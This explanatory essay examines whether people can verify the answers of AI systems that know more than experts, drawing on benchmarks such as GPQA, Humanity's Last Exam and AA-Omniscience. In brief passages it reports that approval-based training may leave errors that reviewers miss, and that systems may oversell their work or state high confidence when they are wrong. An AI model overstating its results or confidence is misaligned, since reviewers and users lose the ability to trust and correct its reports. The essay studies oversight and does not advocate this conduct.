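# Superhuman Knowledge in AI Systems and the Human Ability to Check Their Outputs

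## What does it take to check an answer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer factual and technical questions in more fields than any one person can master. The best known are large language models, programs trained on huge collections of text to produce new text. A lawyer who asks one about chemistry will get a fluent reply. The people who use and supervise these systems therefore often have to judge answers they could not have produced. Checking, or verifying, an answer means finding out whether it is correct by some means other than trusting the system that gave it. The difficulty depends on the question, the person checking and the available evidence, and only loosely on the extent of the system's knowledge.

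Suppose a cardiologist has a patient with an inflamed heart lining, aching joints, a faint pink rash and a fever that spikes every evening. The cardiologist types this into an AI system, which returns a diagnosis of adult-onset Still's disease, a rare inflammatory illness that rheumatologists usually treat. No single test confirms it, so doctors diagnose it after ruling out the infections, cancers and other diseases that look similar. A wrong diagnosis could harm the patient, because steroids, a common treatment for Still's disease, can make an infection worse and hide a lymphoma.

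The system has breadth of knowledge. It covers rheumatology as well as cardiology, and it suggested a disease the cardiologist might not have considered. A rheumatologist who has treated forty such patients has depth, which here means recognizing the disease when it doesn't match the textbook description. Judgement is the ability to decide how to use this knowledge for one patient, including whether to start steroids tonight or wait two days for a biopsy, and whether a detail nobody has mentioned yet, such as a recent trip abroad, should change the plan. Someone can have a lot of one and little of another. None of them makes the diagnosis checkable, because even if the system knew more medicine than every doctor in the hospital, the cardiologist would still have an unconfirmed diagnosis.

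### Four ways of checking

The cardiologist can work out the answer from scratch and see whether it matches. This requires everything that finding the answer requires, and a cardiologist who could confidently diagnose Still's disease unaided would probably not have asked. The method also works cleanly only when there is a single right answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) states formally that if a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can check every other candidate by comparison. If several answers are acceptable, a mismatch doesn't show that either answer is wrong. Even with one right answer, a mismatch shows only that at least one of the two answers is wrong, and it could be the cardiologist's.

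Following the argument step by step takes less invention, but the checker must be able to judge each step and notice when one is missing. The cardiologist can confirm from the chart that the fever comes in the evening, but may not be able to judge whether the patient's level of ferritin, a blood protein that often runs very high in Still's disease, is high enough to tell the disease from a severe infection. Specialists miss errors too. In 2004 a mathematician who had spent about a hundred hours on every detail of a claimed proof of the two-variable Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra, announced that it was correct. According to Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*, the proof had a flaw. Proof checkers, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, rule out such errors, but only for arguments written in a formal language.

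A checker also needs to see the part of the work that contains the mistake. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an experiment in which people gave feedback to an AI programmer after seeing only what its programs did. The system never completed a whole task. The reviewers could not trace the faults in the code because many different faults can produce the same visible output. The system made progress again when it received feedback that drew on the code itself.

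A checker can test an answer against the world by running the program, synthesising the compound or waiting to see whether the forecast was right. The checker need not understand how anyone found the answer, but does need a test that would come out differently if the answer were wrong, time to wait for the result, and the ability to survive a failure. Medicine often lacks all three. Steroids bring down fever in many diseases, so a patient's improvement on them does little to confirm a diagnosis, and a patient with a hidden infection may get worse.

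The remaining option is to rely on signs of reliability, such as an adviser's track record, credentials, agreement with other advisers, and stated confidence. Nearly everyone relies on these signs because they require the least knowledge of the subject, but they do require evidence that the sign correlates with being right. For confidence, that evidence is good calibration, which means that an adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About eight in ten of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Measuring calibration requires comparing many answers with the ground truth, meaning the answers that count as correct for scoring. Without that measurement, a system's statement that it is 90% sure is another unverified claim.

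Deference is adopting an adviser's answer because of who gave it, without assessing its content. It is often sensible, as when a patient defers to a cardiologist, but how sensible depends on how good the signs are that the adviser is reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. A cardiologist who leaves a rheumatological question to a system with a strong record is deferring. The cardiologist shows automation bias by starting steroids because the system diagnosed Still's disease, despite a positive blood culture that points to an infection.

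Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by whether passing guarantees that a claim is true, and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. Proof checkers rank first, followed by executable tests, then physical measurements and simulators, then cited sources. Human experts' judgement ranks sixth, because a system can mislead a person but not a proof checker. A model's opinion of its own work ranks last. The ranking is meant for AI-run research and would need some adjusting for a hospital, but the low rank of human experts deserves to be taken seriously.

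### Why checking can be easier than finding

In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number that cryptographers had made by multiplying two secret primes and published as a challenge. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor for 30 years. The web page *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two factors, and any computer can multiply them in an instant. A reader can also partly check the result by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

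The checker does not have to trust the person who found the answer. Earlier that month an engineer, Eric Lu, posted a factor of the smaller challenge number RSA-260 and said almost nothing about his method beyond what was probably a joke about pencil and paper. A colleague suggested that the work had taken at least seven months. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out that none of this mattered for the check, which is one long division.

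A counterexample works the same way. The Jacobian conjecture says, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials can be undone near every point, it can be undone as a whole. In July 2026 mathematicians working with the AI model Claude Fable found a map in three variables for which this fails, because it sends three different points to the same place. Terence Tao (2026) wrote out the map in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. Its third coordinate is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which equals 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at (1, −3/2, 13/2), −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 at (−1, 3/2, 13/2), and 0 at (0, 0, −1/4). The other two coordinates also agree at all three points, and a short calculation confirms that the map meets the conjecture's condition. Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" of something that looks like a massive miracle, since about 1,300 terms have to cancel, and he thinks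 it very unlikely that brute force would have found it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had a machine-checked version dated the same day as the announcement.

Checking an answer can take less work than finding one because it avoids the search. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains, anyone who can check solutions can in principle find one by proposing candidates and testing each in turn. This is slow when there are many candidates. Whether some clever method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, gives Sudoku and crosswords as everyday examples of puzzles that are easier to check than to solve. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) looks at factual questions that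 describe something indirectly, such as a video game identified by its release year and a fact about the first game in its series. Finding the game can take many web searches, while confirming a proposed game takes a few.

People easily mistake a second asymmetry for this one. Picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models. But recognition depends on knowledge the checker already has, so a cardiologist who never learned the features of Still's disease will not recall them or recognise them on a list.

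AI models also seem to be better at checking answers than at solving problems, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved hard mathematics problems and then marked each step of their own solutions. Human annotators marked the same steps to provide the correct answers. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model marked correctly was higher than the share it had got right. However, a model that approved every step would score as well at marking as at solving, since its marks would be right wherever its steps were. The result therefore shows that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones, which is some ability to check but well short of reliable checking.

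All of this depends on an exact test that covers the whole claim. A diagnosis of Still's disease is partly a claim that nothing else explains the symptoms, so checking it means ruling out each alternative separately. In mathematics, too, a claim can be easier to refute than to prove. Three points were enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, but no number of points could have proved it.

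A forecast has an exact test, but no one can apply it until the outcome is known. If the forecast is a probability, a single outcome may not settle whether it was right, because a dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether the forecaster is well calibrated, and that is evidence more about the forecaster than about tomorrow's weather.

A safety judgement is even harder to check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers the verdict that a powerful new AI system will not act against its developers' intentions. Researchers can't safely test this by putting the system where it could do serious harm. They have to rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. Most nineteenth-century physicists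 wrongly believed in a medium called the luminiferous ether, and later experiments and theory exposed the error. A mistaken safety verdict, however, might not come to light until the system causes a disaster.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In a 2024 post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. Competent people may disagree about what counts as good work on a fuzzy task, such as saying what a research paper implies. Most real work lies somewhere between the two.

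Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is difficult to specify exactly what makes it one. They worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Crisp tasks can also be hard to check. Everyone will agree tomorrow on whether it rained, but nobody can check a forecast against the result tonight. *Benchmarking Real Work* uses "fuzzy" more loosely, for any task that is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether someone has reached it. The post also warns that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, rarely include tasks that are hard to grade, so good scores may overstate how well a system does on long real-world jobs.

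On some fuzzy tasks, checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. Writing an acceptable summary of a report may be easier than judging someone else's borderline summary. The best available check is then an approximate judgment of quality. Choosing answers by such a judgment raises their average quality, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes, but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is good.

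### What gets past a reviewer

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. The reviewer flags 30 of the wrong answers (60%) and 95 of the 950 right ones (10%), so 30 of the 125 flags are correct. The reviewer accepts the other 875 answers, 20 of which are wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer accepts as right, which here is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

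The review reduced the share of errors in the answers users receive from 5% to 2.3%. The reviewer's accuracy alone would not show this improvement, because the reviewer judged 885 answers correctly, while someone who approved every answer would have judged 950 correctly and caught no errors.

Suppose a better system replaces the old one. It makes only 20 errors per 1,000 answers, but they are harder to spot, and the same reviewer catches a fifth of them.

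| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 30 | 4 |
| Right answers flagged | 95 | 98 |
| Answers accepted | 875 | 898 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 20 | 16 |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 80% |

The system makes 60% fewer errors, but its users are barely better off, because 16 errors still reach them, compared with 20 before. Only 8 would have got through if the remaining errors were as easy to spot as the old ones, and all 20 would have if the reviewer could spot none of them. The reviewer's job has also become more discouraging, since only about one flag in 25 now marks a real error, down from one in four. A manager who counts only the errors caught will see them drop from 30 to 4 and conclude that the system has improved sevenfold.

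The numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect a shift in this direction. Developers train many AI systems on human approval. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, at least on tasks where approval is a poor guide to correctness. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, suggests that the grading used in training may similarly lead systems to oversell their work on hard-to-check tasks. Only experiments can settle how strong the effect is for ordinary questions.

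More reviewers of the same kind would not help much, because they would tend to miss the same errors. Scalable oversight methods aim to let weaker supervisors assess the work of a more capable system, for instance by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones, or by having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. To test such a method, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge and laypeople cannot. The experts' judgements serve as the ground truth, and the test measures how much closer laypeople get to it with the method than without.

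## Do AI systems already know more than human experts?

An AI system may know more overall than any one expert but less about each field than the best expert in it. Even if it knows more than each of those specialists in their own field, it may still know less than all experts combined. People who claim that AI has overtaken "human experts" rarely specify which comparison they mean, and the evidence for each differs a lot. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks of exam questions with short answers, because researchers can give people and models the same questions and mark both against the same answer key.

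### GPQA

In late 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A"), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. Skilled people from other fields also tried, with unrestricted web access and typically more than half an hour per question. If they failed, searching the web was not enough to find the answer.

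*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the specialists scored 65% in their own field and GPT-4, the best model of the time, scored 39%. People from outside the field scored 34%, according to CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results. Each question has four options, so even with half an hour on the web, they scored only about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing.

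Specialists scored 65% on questions in their own subject. Once they saw the official answers, they recognised some of their errors as plain mistakes, and setting those aside raises their score to 74%. On the remaining quarter, either they didn't know enough or the official answer was wrong, and the score can't distinguish between these cases.

Leaderboards now mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most people outside the field got wrong. PhD-level experts score 69.7% on it, according to Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard dated 1 September, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.20% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.43%. Fewer than five questions separated first place from tenth. Vals AI has since archived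 the leaderboard. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 54 benchmarks and, in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, count GPQA Diamond among the 13 that the best models have largely exhausted.

There is little sign that developers inflated the scores they published for this test. The research group Epoch AI ran it independently and got 84.5% for GPT-5, compared with the 85.7% OpenAI had reported. None of the top models Epoch tested scored significantly differently from its developer's figure, though with standard errors of two to three points, a small exaggeration could go unnoticed. The high scores are also indirect evidence that the answer key is sound, because a model that worked out its own answers could hardly match 189 of the 198 official ones if many of those were wrong.

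### One specialist and a panel

The experts' 65% is a score in their own field, while the models' scores cover all three fields. On a test that weights the three fields equally, a specialist who scores 65% in one and 34% in each of the others would average (65 + 34 + 34) / 3, or about 44%. GPT-4 scored 39%, which is below that average, and a model that scores 95% in every field is 51 points above it.

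Now let three specialists take the test together, each answering the questions in their own field.

| | Field A | Field B | Field C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in field A | 65% | 34% | 34% | 44% |
| Panel of three specialists | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Model | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The model's lead shrinks to 30 points, because the other 21 came from testing each specialist in all three fields. A model that scored 65% in every field would also beat each specialist overall, by 65% to 44%, despite being no better than any of them in their own field. Adding more fields would lower the specialist's average further. On a test of twenty equally weighted fields, the same person would average under 36%, barely more than someone trained in none of them.

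The 95% is roughly a score on Diamond, while the human figures are for the wider set of questions, so the table is only an illustration. On Diamond, the gap between PhD-level experts and the best model is about 26 points, and the model's breadth of knowledge can't explain that gap if the experts only answered questions in their own fields.

A larger panel would do better. If eleven specialists were each right 65% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 85% of the time. Real specialists share blind spots, which would lower that figure, but they could also raise it by arguing, looking things up and listening to whoever had worked on the problem. The GPQA figures are for individuals, so they don't show how much of the gap such a group would close.

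Medicine offers an example of how much the result depends on which people the AI is compared with. Margondai and colleagues describe a Microsoft-affiliated study from 2025 in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use a search engine or consult colleagues, whereas a hospital doctor with a puzzling case would call a specialist.

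### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 the best models scored above 90% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, so benchmark makers wanted a harder test. In January 2025 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote questions in more than a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Mathematics makes up 41% of the 2,500 public questions. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer.

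The makers tried every question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. After reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve these, about 6,000 candidates remained. Organisers and experts chose the final set from those.

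When the benchmark was released, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored 8.0%. These scores are a poor measure of how much the models knew, because the benchmark's makers had removed the questions the models could answer.

The rise since then is more informative. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in 2025, and *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in January 2026. By the summer, the best score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* was 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5. The website AI Stats lists 64.5% for the same model, a figure from Anthropic for a run "with tools". Tools such as web search can help with obscure facts, but they may also turn up discussions of the questions, which have been public since early 2025. In September 2026, the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset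 of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the set of questions is different.

Nobody seems to have measured how people do on HLE. Its makers' main results cover eight models and no humans. Figures above 90% for human experts circulate online without a clear source, but no individual could score that high. A chemist who answered only the chemistry questions, and got them all right, would score 7%. A mathematician who did the same in mathematics would score 41%, though no mathematician could answer all of those questions. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would add at most about five points. Claude Fable 5 scores higher than either of these hypothetical experts would.

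"Humanity's Last Exam" describes a gap between models and the "expert human frontier". In practice, that frontier consists of the people who contributed the questions, each of whom knew, or believed they knew, the answer to their own question.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Selecting questions that models fail also lets through questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers one of them correctly is counted as having failed.

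Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers. The models solve 80% of the other 950, so the makers discard those 760 and keep 190. They also keep nearly all of the 50 flawed questions, because a model would match a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This filtering raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to about 21%.

These numbers are invented, but the audits suggest that something like this happened. Human review was a weak safeguard because reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than about five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, ran one of its agents over the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions and asked independent experts to assess the results. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*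 (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. Laboratories have made only a handful of its atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and chemists predict it would be a solid at room temperature. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, the forum user Metacelsus thought the question writers had favored "gotchas" over depth.

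The makers' own recheck produced lower numbers. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers overall, and with 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% when the recheck relied on a single reviewer, so some apparent errors in the questions are reviewer errors. The FutureHouse figure may also be too high because some questions draw on contributors' unpublished research experience, and their answers can be right even if they contradict the literature.

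The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. The team, at Alibaba, accepted 668 as written, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, in some cases because experts could not agree. A repair doesn't always mean that the answer was wrong, since some questions were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. Eight leading models scored 7–10 points higher on the revised benchmark than on the original, and 30–40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong. The team used models to help find suspect items, so the revised answer key may lean somewhat towards answers that models give, although human experts made the final decisions.

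Errors like these make the models look worse than they are. If the experts who disputed 15.4% of the answers were right, someone who knew the true answer to every question would score about 85%. To reach the 90% that circulates online, people would have to give some of the same wrong answers as the answer key.

### Have the models seen the questions?

MMLU has been on the open web since 2020, so models may have been trained on its questions and answers, a problem called contamination. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, sampled nine questions from each of the 57 subjects and searched for them online. They flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer word for word and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the 513 questions, which shows that those questions are easy to find online,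 but not that any model memorised them.

To look for memorisation, Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other MMLU questions. One version replaced the names of people and things with descriptions, such as an event connected with them. Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals and 54.5% on these versions, a drop of 7 points. With a plainer paraphrase, their average fell by 5.1 points.

Memorised wording would explain such a drop, but so would harder questions, because a reader who first has to work out who or what a question is about has an extra chance to go wrong. The study had no human comparison group to separate these explanations. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points each, while GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, lost nothing. DeepSeek-R1 got 29.2% on the original questions, barely better than guessing. Epoch AI measured the same model at 71.7% on the much harder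 GPQA, so the study probably made a mistake in running the model or marking its answers. The average drop is also 11.5 points when calculated by subject, which does not match the average calculated by model. The two should nearly agree because each subject had about the same number of questions.

In a third experiment, Reddy and Karmakar hid either a word in the question or one of the wrong options and asked the models to restore it. This test flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions as memorised. But a good reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so the figure probably overstates memorisation.

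Contamination is real, but it would have to be very large to bring a model's score below a single expert's. A score of 95% on GPQA Diamond would fall to 88% if reduced by 7 points, and to about 80% if reduced by the 14.6 points that the worst-affected models lost. Both are still well above the experts' 69.7%. This calculation is rough because the study used older models and a different test, and a model could in principle have memorised all of GPQA.

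New questions avoid this difficulty. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, on problems that were new to everyone. According to Margondai and colleagues, the model worked within the human time limit, and the organisers certified the result as gold-medal standard.

Models have since moved on to research-level problems. On the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. Months later Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for that model and said it had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Original results like these are the best evidence that models don't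 only memorise, since no training data contained, for example, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which nobody had found before.

Newly written questions can still have errors in their answer keys. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), mathematicians wrote new questions and kept those that at most three of five models answered correctly. Several contributors found a mistake in their own question when they wrote out the solution. Many learned from the models' replies and revised their questions, and sometimes their official answers.

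### What short answers leave out

HLE excludes open-ended questions and matters of opinion because a program grades the answers. The HLE paper says that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Riemer and Peter go further, arguing that a bar exam works for people because the understanding needed to pass it carries over to legal work, whereas a model's score shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers. This understates the results a little, because the answers match a key that the models mostly didn't write. But they are right that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model can do the job.

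Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests models on tax assignments that require them to search a client's records and notice problems the client missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, where a pass means meeting at least 95% of the marking criteria. Claude Fable 5.1 passes 9.6%, although it scores 93% on GPQA Diamond. Comparing the models with human experts would require marking accountants' work to the same strict standard.

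AI systems sometimes score low on realistic tasks because the tasks are flawed. When Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected about a third as broken. In one programming task, the grading program required exact phrases that weren't in the instructions, so a correct solution would fail. They kept 82 tasks they judged fair and difficult, and the best system they tested solved 28% of them. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work products, is another attempt to go beyond exam questions.

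Some knowledge never appears in an exam. A rheumatologist who has seen forty cases of Still's disease may recognise the forty-first without being able to explain how. A nurse may know that one laboratory's results always come back a little high, and a field biologist may know which pond the newts have left. HLE invites questions on local customs and unpublished research, but each question needs a short answer that other experts accept. Once a contributor puts such a fact into a public benchmark, later models may learn it.

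Users can close part of this gap by telling the system what they know, for example by including the nurse's note about the laboratory. But someone has to realise that the detail matters, and people who have such knowledge often don't think of it as knowledge.

### One expert, the best experts and all experts

The best AI systems know more than any one expert, at least where knowledge can be tested with short written answers. Their lead is large outside the expert's own field. They also beat the typical PhD-level scientist on GPQA Diamond questions in the scientist's own field, by a margin that is probably too large to be explained by test questions leaking into the training data. Experts still know things about particular patients, instruments or colleagues that no model has had the chance to learn.

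It is less certain whether AI systems know more than the best expert in each field, because benchmarks have not tested this. Someone with a PhD in chemistry isn't the leading authority on every question in a chemistry exam. A fair comparison would give each question to the person best placed to answer it, with a library and plenty of time. AI systems would probably outperform those experts in mathematics now, given their FrontierMath scores and the open problems they have helped to solve. In biology and chemistry, either side could do better, and HLE can't show which while experts still dispute so many of its answers.

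All experts together almost certainly still know more than any AI system. A benchmark with a human answer key could not show otherwise, because someone already knew each correct answer in the key, so even a perfect score would only match the experts' combined knowledge. If a model is right where the key is wrong, its answer counts as an error until someone checks the question by other means. To go beyond what experts know, a system has to discover something nobody knew, as with the Jacobian counterexample, and the clearest cases so far come from mathematics. Even many such discoveries would not give the system the unwritten knowledge of nurses and field biologists.

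## Does knowing more mean judging better?

An AI system could know everything ever published in rheumatology and still give a cardiologist bad advice about a patient who may have Still's disease. Good advice also takes judgement, which has at least four parts. The adviser has to recognise when it is unsure, for instance about whether the patient's ferritin level rules out a severe infection. It has to pick out the facts that matter from a long chart, such as a recent trip abroad. It has to weigh conflicting aims, such as treating the patient tonight and waiting for the biopsy. And it has to notice when the question is wrong. If the cardiologist asks what dose of steroids to give, the best reply may be that nobody has ruled out an infection yet.

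All four draw on knowledge. For example, a doctor who has never heard of tropical fevers won't ask about travel. But researchers can test the four separately, and they have tested some much better than others.

### Knowing when you don't know

On an ordinary exam, a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, so guessing can only help. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test that penalizes wrong answers. A program wrote the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models have no web access and are told to answer only if they are confident.

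A right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. A partly right answer or an abstention earns nothing. The Omniscience Index is the average, multiplied by 100:

Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partly correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of abstentions. The index runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is the share of incorrect answers among the questions a model did not get fully right.

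Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy when the benchmark launched in 2025. On the remaining 61%, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer 64% of the time and GPT-5 81% of the time. Per 100 questions, that is about 39 wrong answers for Grok 4 and 49 for GPT-5. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives Grok 4 a score of about 0 and GPT-5 about −10, though an exam that counted only right answers would have scored them equally. A model that declined every question would also have scored 0. Only three of the 36 models tested scored higher, led by Claude Opus 4.1 at 4.8.

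Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard ranked GPT-6 Astra first in early September 2026, with an index score of 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 second, with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. The number of wrong answers can be calculated from the accuracy and the index.

| Per 100 questions | Grok 4 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
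|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 39 | 39 | 36 | 67 |
| Wrong | 39 | 49 | 31 | 24 |
| Partly right or no answer | 22 | 12 | 33 | 9 |
| Index | 0 | −10 | 5 | 43 |
| Hallucination rate | 64% | 81% | 49% | 73% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 50% | 44% | 54% | 74% |

Fable 5.1 is a more reliable source than Opus 4.1 because it has the right answer more often. Of the definite answers it gives, 74% are right, compared with 54% for Opus 4.1. But it is also less likely to decline to answer when it lacks the right answer, and gives a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.1. If it had declined as often as Opus 4.1 in those cases, it would have made 16 errors instead of 24 and scored 51.

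GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher on the index than Fable 5.1 despite lower accuracy, which means it made fewer errors. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 on a broader index of AI ability, so the more capable model overall was not better at judging its own limits.

The hallucination rate is a rough measure of self-knowledge because it counts a wild guess the same as a well-founded mistake. Telling them apart requires asking models how confident they are. Margondai and colleagues cite earlier work in which models mostly stated 80–100% confidence whether or not they were right. They add that human experts usually know the limits of their competence. This is plausible, but they give no human scores on the same questions.

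The index also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If it loses four points, the chance has to be above 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered only 16% of questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly. With the standard penalty it scores −6, worse than Grok 4. With the fourfold penalty it scores −72 and Grok 4 scores −117, so a hospital might reasonably prefer Haiku 4.5 even though it knows less.

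### Choosing what matters and weighing aims

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested medical advice on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for help. Ten cases came from each of ten specialties, with details altered to protect the patients. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a particular blood test or sending the patient to the emergency department, for a total of 4,249 actions.

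A panel of 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists, supplied the ground truth. Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9 on whether its benefits outweighed its harms. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends an action the raters considered harmful, and an error of omission if it leaves out one they considered necessary. An error counts as severe only if all three raters put it in that category.

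In the study's 2026 revision, advice from the best model could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and advice from the worst in 24.6%. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to spot when checking the advice because a plan with a missing test reads like a complete one.

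The first version of the study, from December 2025, compared these results with exam scores. Across 31 models, safety had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA Diamond scores, which means exam performance accounted for a little over a third of the variance in safety. Wu and colleagues also measured completeness, the share of cases in which a model recommended every action that would cause at least moderate harm if omitted. The best model scored 67%. None of the exams or general benchmarks correlated significantly with completeness, although with so few models only a fairly strong correlation would have been significant.

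Ten internists answered 30 of the cases using web searches and medical references but no AI. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. The average model's plans were more complete than the internists'. The internists were generalists answering questions that another generalist had already found too hard, so the comparison shows that the best models advise more safely than a generalist working alone, but not how they compare with a specialist. The revision added a trial in which 101 physicians wrote better plans with access to AI.

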